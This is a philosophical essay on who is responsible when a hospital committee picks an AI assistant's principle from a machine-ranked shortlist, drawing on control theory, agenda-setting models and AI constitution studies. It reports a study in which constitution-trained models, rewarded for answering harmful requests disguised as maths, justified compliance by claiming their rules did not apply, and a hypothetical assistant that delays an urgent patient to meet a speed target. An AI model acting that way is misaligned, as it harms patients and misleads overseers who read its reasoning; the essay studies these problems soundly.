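That second position has several defenders. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version from Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable. We accept this if engineers have reduced the overall risk, kept the danger to each person low and made failures as rare as the technology allows. Simpson and Müller think we can treat AI the same way. Huzeyfe Demirtas argued in 2025 that responsibility gaps are old, inevitable and unproblematic.

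Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that we know what reasonable care means for a bridge but still disagree about what it means for AI, so the comparison assumes what it needs to prove. Their reply is persuasive in the hospital case because there is no agreed standard for how many old messages a committee should test a principle on, or how many rejected candidates it should read.

The handbook chapter considers what we would lose if a gap existed. Blame helps prevent further wrongs, but a programmer can sometimes fix a faulty system when nobody is to blame. Blame also affirms the victim's worth, but a funeral can do that too. Gogoshin assumes that gaps arise where people use AI, but denies that they are unique to AI or result from it. On this view, our practices of blame were already deeply flawed, and AI does not threaten what is valuable in them. Champagne replies that a responsibility gap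 that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. At most, this shows that a gap is a loss of some kind. Simpson and Müller can agree and say that the loss is worth accepting for safer roads or better medicine.

John Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Da Silva explains that Danaher has in mind tragic choices, in which even the right action harms somebody in a way that seems to demand a response. We can pretend that no such choice exists, make somebody bear the burden of it, or delegate it to a machine. Danaher thinks delegation is sometimes best, because a machine feels no anguish about choosing.

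Sorting messages can be a tragic choice, since an understaffed hospital will always keep somebody waiting. But the harm in the hospital case did not result from one, because an exception for emergencies would have avoided it. A hospital that uses Danaher's argument also cannot point to its committee as the responsible party, because the machine relieves people of the burden only if the committee's vote does not make them responsible.

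### Taking responsibility by an act of will

If nobody is responsible for an outcome, perhaps somebody can volunteer to take responsibility. Organisations often expect their leaders to do this, but Da Silva summarises a dilemma that Kiener raised in 2022. A chief executive who is not blameworthy does not become so by holding the job, and if she is blameworthy, there was no responsibility gap to fill. Kiener proposes instead that a person can take responsibility after the event and accept the consequences that a fully responsible person would have faced. He draws on David Enoch, who nevertheless thinks that we cannot choose to be blameworthy.

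Elinor Mason is more optimistic about such acts. According to Gogoshin, she holds that by taking responsibility we can become responsible even for things we did not fully control, such as acts that express a hidden bias. But Mason limits this to a person's own actions, and values it mainly within personal relationships. It is doubtful that the assistant's sorting of a stranger's message counts as a person's own action or belongs to a personal relationship.

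The chair of the hospital's committee could still take responsibility by apologising, answering the patient's questions and accepting a duty to put things right. If Enoch is correct, though, this would not narrow the gap in blame. It also does not depend on having selected the principle, since a director who had never seen the list could do the same. If the selection itself matters, it must be because it gives the chooser some control over what the machine does.

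### Control without a hand on the controls

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy is to design systems for "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out this idea in 2018. They took Fischer and Ravizza's account of control, which concerns a person's own decision-making, and extended it to systems made up of people and machines. Such a system can be under meaningful human control without anyone watching the machine or approving each output, if it meets two conditions.

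The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the facts change so that those reasons support a different action, the system should act differently.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly blame or praise them for those effects.

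On this view, a person can control a machine from a distance and in advance. The view is therefore the most promising basis for claiming that whoever selects an AI's principles remains responsible, because a guiding principle seems to be exactly the means by which people's reasons could influence the machine.

### The argument from selection

Applied to the hospital, the case for saying that selection closes the gap would be:

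1. The committee chose the principle.
2. The assistant acted on that principle when it put the patient's message last.
3. When a machine acts on a principle, its act answers to the reasons of whoever chose the principle.
4. People are responsible for acts that answer to their reasons.
5. Therefore, the committee is responsible for what the assistant did, and there is no gap.

Premise 1 is true in the ordinary sense that the committee voted for one of ten options. But like Sparrow's pilot, the committee relied on earlier judgements by a machine, which had already discarded 990 candidates. If the members took the top principle only because it was ranked first, they hardly chose it on its merits.

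Premise 2 is true because the case says so, but it leaves out some of the assistant's work. The principle mentions neither language nor urgency. The assistant had to infer that messages in broken English would take longer to understand and that a slow reply would lower the hourly count. Another system might have answered urgent messages early, before the patients got worse and needed more of the staff's time. So the committee set the aim, and the assistant determined much of what it meant in practice. This probably happens outside hospitals too, since Clifford and colleagues found that two ways of applying the same list of principles often gave conflicting results.

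The argument fails at premise 3. An act can follow a principle and still defeat the purpose for which someone chose it. Suppose the members wanted to serve more patients per hour so that sick people would get help sooner. That reason counts against leaving an urgent message until last. The assistant followed the principle but did not respond to the reason, so it fails the tracking condition. If the members chose the principle because it ranked first, they had no reason concerning patients that the assistant could respond to. The premise holds only if they believed that speed mattered more than urgency, and in that case the patient has someone to blame but is no safer.

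A defender might reply that a better principle would state its purpose, for example "serve more patients per hour so that nobody in danger has to wait". An assistant trained on that sentence would at least have been given the relevant reason. Anthropic's constitution for Claude similarly explains its reasoning at length. But adding a purpose requires editing the principle, and a person who only selects from a list depends on the machine to have included one.

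Even when an act is responsive to a person's reasons, premise 4 needs an exception for excuses, such as having relied on a supplier's credible but false assurance about emergencies.

The hospital may also fail the tracing condition, which requires the same person to understand both what the assistant will do and their own moral responsibility for it. The committee's members know that patients may rightly blame them, but may be unable to understand what the assistant will do with their principle. The supplier's engineers may understand the assistant much better, but assume that the hospital is responsible for how the assistant sorts patients.

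### What the choice can and cannot close

The committee may still be responsible, for the same reason the epileptic driver is. It adopted a rule that put sick people at risk, and it could have foreseen the danger. This reasoning holds even if the assistant's act does not express the committee's values.

Selection makes some harms easier to foresee. A hospital that bought the assistant without seeing any principle might have no idea whose messages it would put last. A committee that reads "more patients per hour" can ask which patients take longest to serve, and would quickly think of people who need an interpreter. Selection can therefore narrow the culpability gap for harms that a careful reader of the principle would have anticipated. If the message had gone last because of a quirk of training that nobody could have guessed from the principle, the committee would have an excuse and the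 gap would remain. Part of the gap could also remain if the members were only slightly careless and the harm was very great.

The moral accountability gap is harder to close. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, observes that when nobody understands how an AI system reached a result, a human intermediary can at best explain the intentions behind its use. The committee can tell the patient why it wanted shorter queues, but not why the assistant placed her message behind forty others or why the software left a principle about urgency off the list. Buddeberg thinks effective human oversight requires an overseer who knows how the system operates, can weigh the moral and legal issues in each decision, and has enough time to do so. Voting on a principle does not by itself meet any of these requirements.

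If the hospital is public, selection helps public accountability somewhat, because citizens get a published sentence and a named committee they can question. However, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite research by Stavros Zouridis and colleagues on how automation moves discretion in public agencies from the officials who deal with citizens to software experts and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees. In the hospital, whoever wrote the scoring formula has this kind of discretion, since a different formula could have produced a different list of ten. The committee can account for its choice, but only the supplier can explain how the list was made, and it may regard the formula as a trade secret.

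Selection could narrow or widen the active responsibility gap. When named people are given the decision, they know they have a duty to look for harms before patients suffer them. But the engineers may assume the vote settled the ethical questions, while the committee assumes the engineers would never have listed a dangerous principle. Both groups would then check less than they would have alone. Even if the committee members know their duty, they can't fulfil it without the training to recognise a risky principle, the time to try it on real messages, and the authority to reject all ten.

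## Choosing, picking and ratifying: who really decides

The argument from selection began with the claim that the committee chose its principle. But the minutes would show only that a majority voted for the first item on a list of ten, and people can cast that vote in very different ways.

### Three ways to cast the same vote

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking in 1977. In *Picking vs. Choosing*, Sunstein explains that we choose when we decide on the basis of reasons, so our preferences determine which option we take. We pick when we are indifferent between the options and simply take one, as shoppers often do. People can also ratify, or accept, what somebody or something else has already decided.

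In the hospital, the members would be choosing if they compared "serve more patients per hour" with a lower-ranked principle, such as "answer the patients who have waited longest", and voted for speed because they thought it would shorten the wait for nearly everybody. They would be picking if the top two principles were "serve more patients per hour" and "increase the number of patients served each hour", and they took the first because both meant the same thing. They would be ratifying if they read the top line, saw that it had the highest score and approved it.

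According to *The Concept of Picking*, when reasons do not single out one option, a person has to use a process unrelated to reasons, and in the right circumstances such picking is as desirable as choosing. A committee would waste its time debating two equivalent wordings all afternoon, but it would be at fault if it picked between principles that differ in ways that matter to patients.

Ratifying is harder to assess, because people can do it for good reasons. A member might know that the supplier's earlier lists had worked well in twenty other hospitals, but that is a reason to trust the list rather than a reason for the principle itself. A body whose official role is to ratify a finished set of principles can still choose, if it weighs the set on its merits and would reject a bad one.

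### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models how someone with every right to decide can end up ratifying other people's choices. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have limited control over their company's board. The top executives may dominate the board, but they often rubber-stamp projects that the company's divisions propose.

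The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects and recommends one. Here the principal is the selector, the agent is the machine and the projects are candidate principles. At first the candidates all look alike, and at least one is bad enough that the selector would not choose blindly. The probability that the selector learns enough to judge the candidates is E, which depends on her effort, and the probability that the machine does so is e.

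- If the selector is informed, she adopts the principle she prefers, whatever the machine recommends.
- If only the machine is informed, she accepts its recommendation, because on average that is better than guessing or adopting nothing.
- If neither is informed, she adopts nothing.

So the selector decides with probability E, and the machine in effect decides with probability (1 − E)e.

How much effort should she make? Let B be what her preferred principle is worth to her, and let a be the chance that the machine's recommendation suits her. In the simplest version of the model, a recommendation that doesn't suit her is worth nothing. Effort becomes more expensive as she gets closer to certainty, so suppose for illustration that it costs B·E²/2. Her expected payoff is then

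B·E + (1 − E)·e·a·B − B·E²/2.

Raising E slightly increases the first term at a rate of B. It reduces the second at a rate of a·e·B, because she would have got that much by following the recommendation anyway. The extra effort costs B·E. She should stop where the net gain equals the cost, at B − a·e·B = B·E, which gives

E = 1 − a·e.

With e = 0.9, two machines that differ only in how well they match the selector give these results:

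| Chance that the recommendation suits her (a) | Her best effort (E) | How often the machine in effect decides | Share of unsuitable recommendations she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 41% | 45% |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 73% | 81% |

The better the machine matches the selector, the less she checks it. She still ends up with an unsuitable principle less often, about 7% of the time instead of 20%. But when a well-matched machine recommends an unsuitable principle, she is much less likely to catch it. A hospital could therefore have an excellent record even though its committee decides very little. If responsibility depends on control, the record alone won't show that the committee is responsible.

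A committee member has a weak defence if she says that checking more would have been irrational, because E is the best effort for her, not for the patients. With the cost formula above, her stake B cancels out, but in the general model a principal supervises more when she has more to gain. A member who loses little when a patient comes to harm may therefore check less than patients need. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model in which some workers delegate tasks to AI without verifying the results. Their private gain from delegating does not match the institution's interest in quality.

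Aghion and Tirole identify several things that increase a subordinate's real authority, including an overloaded superior, an urgent decision and a larger number of superiors. The last applies to committees, since each member does all the work of her own checking but shares the benefit with everyone else. Company directors and external thesis examiners who do nothing until the documents arrive usually lack the time to do anything but approve them. A committee that doesn't think about how to sort patients' messages until it receives the ranked shortlist is in the same position.

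A boss who gives up some control may get better proposals, because an employee who expects to be overruled has less incentive to look for good projects. This benefit mostly disappears when a machine writes the proposals. A language model will draft 1,000 candidates however often the committee overrules it, although the engineers who maintain it might become discouraged.

Even an uninformed principal can use her authority to get information. Aghion and Tirole describe a case in which one of the plausible projects would harm her and the agent can prove which one it is. She can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal is not the harmful one. The hospital's committee could likewise have refused to approve any principle until the supplier showed, on a sample of old messages, that the principle would not delay emergencies. This works only if the committee can verify the evidence,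 so a supplier's assurance would not be enough.

Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the same distinction to commercial AI. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off. The developer's training limits what the system will recommend, and customers can neither see nor renegotiate those limits. Park gave models 20 decisions with two options each and changed the context in ways that could justify a different recommendation. Llama, an open model, was much less able to change its recommendation after its developer trained it to follow values such as safety and honesty. Leading commercial models were at least about as rigid as the trained Llama.

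These were management decisions, so the results may not apply to drafting principles. But they suggest that if the hospital's committee rejects all ten principles and asks the same model for ten more, even with better instructions, the new ones may make much the same trade-offs. Park worries that without tests of this kind, an organisation cannot tell whether it is making its own judgement or adopting the model's.

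### The power to set the agenda

So far, the selector's problem has been that she knows too little. But even a perfectly informed selector can lose control if someone else decides what she can vote on.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analyses votes on public spending, such as school budgets, in which an official makes one proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. The official wants the largest budget that will pass. If voters reject the proposal, spending reverts to a fallback level the official does not control.

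Suppose a voter's ideal budget is 50 and the fallback is 10, and she dislikes a budget more the further it is from 50 in either direction. The fallback is 40 below her ideal, so she will accept any budget up to 90, which is 40 above it, and the official can propose 90 and get it. If the fallback were 30, she would accept at most 70. A lower fallback therefore leads to a higher budget, because it makes saying no worse for the voter.

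The hospital's committee would be in a similarly weak position if rejecting the list meant having no assistant and thousands of unread messages. Having ten options instead of one helps only if some of them are close to what the committee wants. Suppose we could score each principle by how much weight it gives to speed. The committee's ideal is 50, and the ten principles range from 81 to 90. The members compare all ten carefully and adopt the one at 81. They have chosen in the full sense, for reasons, but they are still 31 points from their ideal because somebody else made a list with nothing closer.

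The comparison is limited because Romer and Rosenthal's official knows what the voters want and takes advantage of it, whereas a scoring formula has no aims and may contain no information about the hospital's fallback. But a formula that rewards quick replies will fill the list with principles about speed even if nobody intended it. A supplier who wants a sale may also know exactly how long the hospital's backlog is.

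Oregon's school budgets provide some evidence that the fallback matters. Before 1987, a district whose voters rejected a proposed levy often fell back to very low spending, or none. From 1987 to 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with a low fallback. A hospital could similarly protect its committee by keeping its existing procedure for sorting messages until the committee finds a principle it wants.

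A good fallback may not help for long if the proposals keep coming. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, adapting each to what the voters have approved so far. When the possible policies are varied enough, the setter gets their favourite outcome from any starting point, even though the voters understand what is going on. If a supplier can keep proposing revisions to the assistant's principles, a committee could approve every revision by majority vote and still end up with principles that mainly suit the supplier.

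### Counting what the selection adds

We can roughly compare the machine's contribution with the selector's by measuring how much uncertainty each removes about which principle the hospital will adopt. We measure this in bits, where halving the number of equally likely candidates removes one bit.

If all 1,000 candidates are equally likely at the start, cutting them to ten removes log₂(1,000 ÷ 10), or about 6.6 bits of uncertainty. Choosing one of the ten removes at most log₂(10), or about 3.3 bits. So even if the committee is equally likely to adopt any principle on the list, its choice accounts for only a third of the total reduction.

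The committee's share shrinks if it favours the top of the list, a tendency that researchers have measured in other settings. Suppose it takes the top principle 80% of the time and is equally likely to take any of the other nine the rest of the time. Its selection then removes

0.8 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.8) + 0.2 × log₂(9 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.26 + 1.10 ≈ 1.4 bits.

The machine's cut now accounts for more than four-fifths of the total, and a committee that always took the top principle would add nothing.

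The obvious objection is that a predictable choice can still be fully one's own. Suppose that under nine of the ten principles the assistant would ignore patients who cannot pay, and under the tenth it would treat rich and poor alike. Anyone who knew the committee's members could almost certainly predict their vote, so the vote would remove almost no uncertainty. Yet it would express their values as clearly as any vote could. If the committee rolled a ten-sided die instead, it would contribute the full 3.3 bits without choosing anything.

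I think this objection succeeds against using the count as a measure of responsibility.

 

The count is also the same for ten paraphrases of one policy as for ten different policies. But it does show how little influence a shortlist leaves the selector, even one who uses all of that influence well.

### Reasons or rank

A better test is whether the vote would have changed if the reasons had changed, or only if the ranking had.

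We can apply it to the hospital by first shuffling the list without changing the principles or the facts. A member who chose speed because it would shorten waiting times will still vote for it, even if it is now seventh. A member who was ratifying will vote for whatever is now at the top. We then restore the original order and change a fact, so that a third of the patients now need an interpreter. The member who chose will reconsider, because a rule about patients per hour would now disadvantage many people, while the member who ratified will vote as before.

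This extends Fischer and Ravizza's test of control by holding the ranking fixed when the facts change. Without that step, the result could be misleading. If many patients had needed interpreters, good software might have ranked the speed principle lower, and a committee that always approved the top item would then have adopted a different principle. Its vote would have varied with the reasons only because the software's scores did.

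One might reply that people often respond to reasons through instruments. A nurse who treats a fever because of a thermometer reading is responding to the fever, but the nurse knows what a thermometer measures and would distrust a reading of 60 degrees. A committee could similarly claim to respond to reasons through scores if it understood them and would question an absurd result. It would have to know, for example, whether a high score meant that a principle fitted people's past preferences or that it would be a good rule for a hospital.

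Following the ranking is harmless when the options are equivalent, because reasons could not have decided between them. Ignoring the ranking does not prove that a member has chosen well, either. A member who always votes for speed, wherever it is ranked and whatever the facts about the patients, is independent of the machine but no more responsive to reasons than the member who ratifies. The test is hypothetical, but a hospital could approximate it by giving members the list in different orders.

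### Hard choices and commitment

The test helps less when the reasons themselves favour neither option. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that machines most need human input in these cases, and that designers should build machines that can recognise them.

Her paper *Hard Choices* describes choices between two options where each is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. The hospital might face such a choice between "answer the patients who have waited longest" and "answer the patients whom a quick reply would help most". The first is fairer to those who have waited, and the second does more good.

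Two principles may not be equally good even if neither is better. Chang tests whether they are equal by slightly improving one of them. Suppose the hospital adds to the waiting-time principle a promise to tell everybody how long they will wait. If the two principles had been equally good, the improved one would now be better than its rival. If the members still think that neither is better, the original two were not equally good. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that we can compare them even though neither is better and they are not equally good.

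She denies that ignorance makes these choices hard. You can taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, know exactly how much you like each, and still find that neither tastes better, even after somebody adds whipped cream to the pie. The lack of a common unit doesn't make them hard either. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but we know which contributes more to a person's well-being.

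Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that the difficulty comes from more than ignorance, but notes that a minority of philosophers disagree. In a hospital, ignorance will often be a large part of the difficulty, so the committee should find out how many patients each principle would help before it concludes that the two are on a par.

Chang holds that two options being on a par never makes it permissible to choose between them by flipping a coin. People can instead commit to one value over another. *Hard choices, Fredkin's paradox and is ethics a waste of time* (2018) explains that, on her view, we may create a new reason for ourselves by making such a commitment, even after we seem to have exhausted the reasons we had. If the committee commits to fairness between people who are waiting, it gains a reason that no scoring system could have found in the data, because the reason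 did not exist before the commitment.

Other philosophers agree that arbitrary choice seems wrong in such cases but do not accept that commitment creates reasons. *The Act of Choice* gives a more modest account, in which people need to choose because they often cannot judge which option is best. Choosing still differs from random picking because it often uses abilities that random picking does not. *Hard Choices and Ultimate Ends* argues that, of two ways of choosing arbitrarily, "plumping" for an option is impermissible but picking one can be legitimate.

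Chang's view is most convincing when people choose for themselves. Someone who commits to a career in philosophy bears most of the consequences if it goes badly. When the committee commits to a principle, the consequences fall on patients, who made no commitment. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea to decisions that involve several groups of people and concludes that weighing the options becomes political, because the groups have different interests and unequal power. A commitment can make the principle the committee's own and oblige its members to answer for it, but it does not give a patient who loses out a reason to accept it.

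### What a single score conceals

A committee can commit itself only if it realises that it faces a hard choice, and a numerical ranking can hide this. Wang argues that a system designed to maximise a weighted score cannot identify such choices. One score must be higher than, lower than or equal to another, so scores cannot represent two options that are on a par.

Suppose the supplier's software scores the hospital's two principles out of ten for fairness and for medical benefit. The waiting-time principle gets 9 for fairness and 4 for medical benefit, and the other gets 4 and 9. With equal weights, both average 6.5. If an engineer sets the weight on fairness at 0.51 instead of 0.50, the waiting-time principle scores 6.55 and the other 6.45. The committee sees the ranking but not that it depended on a difference of 0.01 in the engineer's weighting.

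*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that no set of such weights could be correct, because values like liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, a view it takes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Constitutional AI is meant to avoid this problem by stating values in words. But if a machine scores the principles before anybody adopts them, the process still depends on numbers, which people who later read the constitution will not see.

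The ranking could be more informative. Wang discusses work by Bertsimas and colleagues, who simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States. Sharing organs over longer distances reduces regional inequality, but it also increases transport time and the risk of organ damage. For each policy, the researchers recorded deaths, regional differences in access and transport distance separately. They could then rule out any policy that was worse than another on at least one measure and better on none, and they left the choice among the remaining policies to policymakers.

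A supplier could present principles in the same way, with separate scores and no overall order. The committee would at least see what it gained and lost with each. It would still have to work out which choices were hard, because a plainly worse option can survive this kind of elimination by being slightly better in some trivial respect. Wang accepts that language models can describe a choice as hard, so a model could help by explaining why two principles are difficult to compare. The explanation would be useful only if the committee received it along with the scores.

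In the original hospital case, the committee did not face a hard choice, because an emergency exception would plainly have improved the principle. But to see this, a member would have had to anticipate how the assistant would apply it.

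## What a person who chooses a principle can know about its effects

Another way for the hospital to keep people in charge of its assistant would be to have a nurse approve each decision about whom to answer next. She could read the urgent message in broken English before approving the order, whereas the ethics committee read only a sentence about patients per hour. At first sight, the nurse meets the knowledge condition much better than the committee.

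But the committee has some advantages. If the hospital gets 500 messages a day, a nurse who spends a minute on each will need more than eight hours, while a committee can spend an afternoon on one sentence. The committee can also publish the sentence, so that interpreters and patients can object before anyone comes to harm. Amanda Askell of Anthropic told Lawfare that publishing Claude's constitution helps people tell whether a model's bad behaviour was intentional or a mistake in training. If the committee changes the sentence, the change may improve every later decision, whereas a nurse's correction helps one patient.

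The committee can also know something about rates. Suppose the speed principle leads to serious harm in one message out of 10,000. A nurse approving a single decision has little reason to expect harm. But the assistant handles 15,000 messages in 30 days, and the chance of at least one serious harm in that time is

1 − 0.9999^15,000 ≈ 78%.

We would expect about 18 over a year. If the members knew the rate, they could be nearly certain that the principle would harm somebody, without being able to say whom. Some philosophers think that is specific enough to meet the knowledge condition. However, the members cannot get the rate from the principle's wording, so somebody has to measure it.

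The number of cases also makes mistakes worse. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) compares the people and programs that judge an AI's answers with judges in court. Judges develop the law one case at a time, which gives others time to review and correct them, but a model's way of applying a principle can spread across millions of conversations as soon as a company releases the model. A badly chosen principle can delay every urgent message of the same kind until somebody notices, where a tired nurse might overlook one.

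How much the committee can know depends partly on the type of principle. According to Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (2026), hard-edged rules in the US Constitution, such as the minimum age for House members, seldom cause disputes, and most of the interesting arguments are about its open-ended provisions. "Answer messages in the order they arrive" is a hard-edged rule. A committee that chose it would know almost exactly what the assistant would do, including that an urgent message would wait behind forty routine ones. "Put patients in need first" would probably be better for the patient who sent the urgent message, but the committee would know less about the order in which the assistant would answer messages.

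"Serve more patients per hour" looks hard-edged because anyone can count patients, but it only sets a target.

### How much a sentence leaves open

Even a familiar word like "harassment" can need a long definition, because people disagree about who counts as harassed. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes one that runs to more than 300 lines. It is meant to make a language model classify conversations by the definition rather than by anyone's prior opinions, and removing any of its rules would leave some borderline case unresolved.

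The committee's five-word principle leaves open whether the assistant has served a patient when it sends an automatic reply, when a nurse answers or when the problem is solved. It also leaves open whether a worried patient who writes three times counts as one patient or three. The committee may never have discussed these questions, but the assistant's behaviour will depend on some answer to them.

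Most systems also have several principles, which someone or something has to weigh against each other. Buyl and colleagues measured how much room for judgment this leaves. They used the 21 statements that Huang and colleagues had given the American public to start from, such as "The AI should be as helpful to the user as possible." They applied these to two datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, they asked the model GPT-4o which answer each principle favoured, and let it reply that the principle did not clearly favour either.

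Each of the 21 principles was neutral between the two answers in more than half of the comparisons. In 15–20% of comparisons, at least two principles favoured different answers. For example, one user asked how to convince a friend that atheism is the way to go. "Be helpful" favoured a reply asking how the user wanted to persuade the friend, while "Balance both sides" favoured one asking whether the user would like to know how belief in God could be good for the friend. The human annotator and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the second reply, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, chose the first.

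Buyl and colleagues used such conflicts to estimate how each annotator, human or machine, ranked the principles. In one dataset, people gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 mostly put supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views at the top. The researchers scored the difference between two rankings from 0% (identical) to 100% (reversed), so a random ranking would average about 50%. The three models differed from the people by 35% to 53% in this dataset and by 16% to 25% in the other.

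The human annotators did not follow the principles reliably either. Even when every principle that favoured an answer favoured the same one, they chose the other answer 29% of the time in the first dataset and 14% in the second.

These figures depend on GPT-4o's reading of each principle, which could be wrong, and the models date from 2024. Newer models may rank principles more like people do. But whichever model is used, a person who approves an unordered list of principles still leaves the order to something else. Writing more principles does not solve this. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles covers more cases but probably creates more conflicts, while making principles more specific reduces conflicts but may leave more cases uncovered.

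The hospital's problem is slightly different because its principle is relevant to almost every pair of messages. One message is nearly always quicker to deal with than the other. If the committee adopted no other principle, it has nothing else in writing to outweigh speed. The assistant might still put a heart attack first because its developer trained it to treat emergencies as important, but the committee can't tell from the principle's wording how strong that training is.

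### The same words in different models

A committee that knew exactly what it meant by a principle would still need to know how a particular model responds to it. *MedConstBench* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in medical ethics by giving ten open models the same questions under four conditions: no constitution, the American Medical Association's principles, World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on AI for health, and a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". The models received the constitutions as instructions after they had been trained, so the experiment does not show what training on them would do.

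The questions included 400 clinical dilemmas that the researchers generated with Claude and checked by hand. The nine other models marked each answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria covering respect for patients' autonomy, justice, avoiding harm and doing good. On a sample of 100 items, the models' combined marks correlated with human marks at 0.76, close to the correlation of 0.79 between human markers.

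The WHO text gave the best overall result for eight of the ten models on the dilemmas. It raised the average score of one small model, MiMo-7B, from 1.52 to 1.71, but lowered that of another, Llama-3-8B, from 1.57 to 1.25. Llama-3-8B's score for justice fell from 1.30 to 1.04, although the text emphasizes fair access to care. The "do no harm" prompt lowered the overall scores of five models, and in four of them even the score for avoiding harm fell slightly.

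A hospital committee reading these texts would have had no reason to expect these results. The WHO guidance is a sensible choice, and the committee could have debated adopting it for Llama-3-8B for weeks without discovering the problem. A trial would have helped. Yang and colleagues found that testing a model on only 30 dilemmas identified the same best constitution as testing it on all 400 about 90% of the time. However, their scoring gives higher marks to answers that explicitly mention things like consent and vulnerable groups, so a high score does not prove that a model would treat patients well.

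Training a model on a constitution may affect it more deeply than an instruction would, but the effect isn't necessarily permanent. Askell and colleagues write that the constitution "directly shapes Claude's behavior", but that the behaviour might not always match its ideals. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) tested how well such training lasts. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on constitutions with five rules, including avoiding harm and preferring certain cheeses. After training, the models almost always chose the listed cheeses, which the original model rarely did.

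The researchers then rewarded the original model and the constitution-trained models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Halfway through, the constitution-trained models gave harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for the original. By the end, the rates were about the same. A model whose constitution had no rule against harm changed about as slowly, so the rule doesn't seem to explain the delay.

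For 92% of the constitution-trained models' harmful answers, the written reasoning included an argument that the rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. A committee that checked an assistant by reading its reasoning might therefore see the chosen principle mentioned often and wrongly conclude that the assistant was following it.

Khursheed and colleagues also compared the same rules with and without a reason attached, and found little difference in behaviour. This is some evidence against the suggestion that the hospital could fix its principle by adding the purpose behind it, but it is fairly weak, because the attached reason was that the rules served American interests, which is an odd basis for avoiding harm. They also cite earlier experiments in which explanations did help.

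The committee may not be able to tell which principle the assistant has learned by watching what it does. Clifford and colleagues had two models each write a list of principles to explain the same set of human preferences. The two lists differed substantially in meaning but predicted new preferences almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%. Similarly, an assistant that sorts a month of old messages sensibly might be putting urgent patients first, or it might be putting short messages first when the urgent ones happened to be short that month.

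### Vague instructions and moral distance

Ignorance about a principle's effects, which I have so far treated as a misfortune, can also be convenient. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025, *Nature*) reports 13 experiments on what people ask machines to do for them when cheating pays.

In the first two main studies, participants privately watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so anyone who reported a six after rolling a one made an extra five cents. Some participants reported the numbers themselves. Others gave the job to a machine, in one of three ways:

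| How the participant made the report | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers personally | 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of example reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 12% to 16% |

The range for the dial comes from *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release about the research from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to the four methods. In the second, with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose to report for themselves. About half used the machine, and their results nearly matched those of the first study.

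The drop to 75% surprised the researchers, who had expected explicit rules to keep people about as honest as reporting in person. The drop was much larger when people no longer had to spell out the lie. To cheat with rules, a participant had to enter something like "if I roll a one, report a six", whereas with the dial they could ask for profit without specifying how to get it.

Of these methods, choosing among three sets of examples is the closest to choosing from a ranked shortlist, because someone else had prepared the options. Köbis and colleagues showed the sets to a separate group of people and asked what a machine trained on each would do. The most common prediction was right for every set. Many of the participants who chose dishonest examples therefore probably knew what the machine would do. The method made it easier for them to deny that knowledge but did not remove it.

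Zoe Rahwan, one of the researchers, says in the press release that AI creates "a convenient moral distance" between people and their actions. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments measured people's choices and didn't measure how distant they felt. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern.

The distance seems to depend more on the form of the instruction than on the machine. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words for both a machine and a human agent. The participants reported that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. There was no good evidence that they asked for more cheating from the machine. In the fourth study, which replaced the die with a tax on earnings, paid to the Red Cross, people wanted the machine to declare slightly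 less of their income than the human agent, 83% on average compared with 85%.

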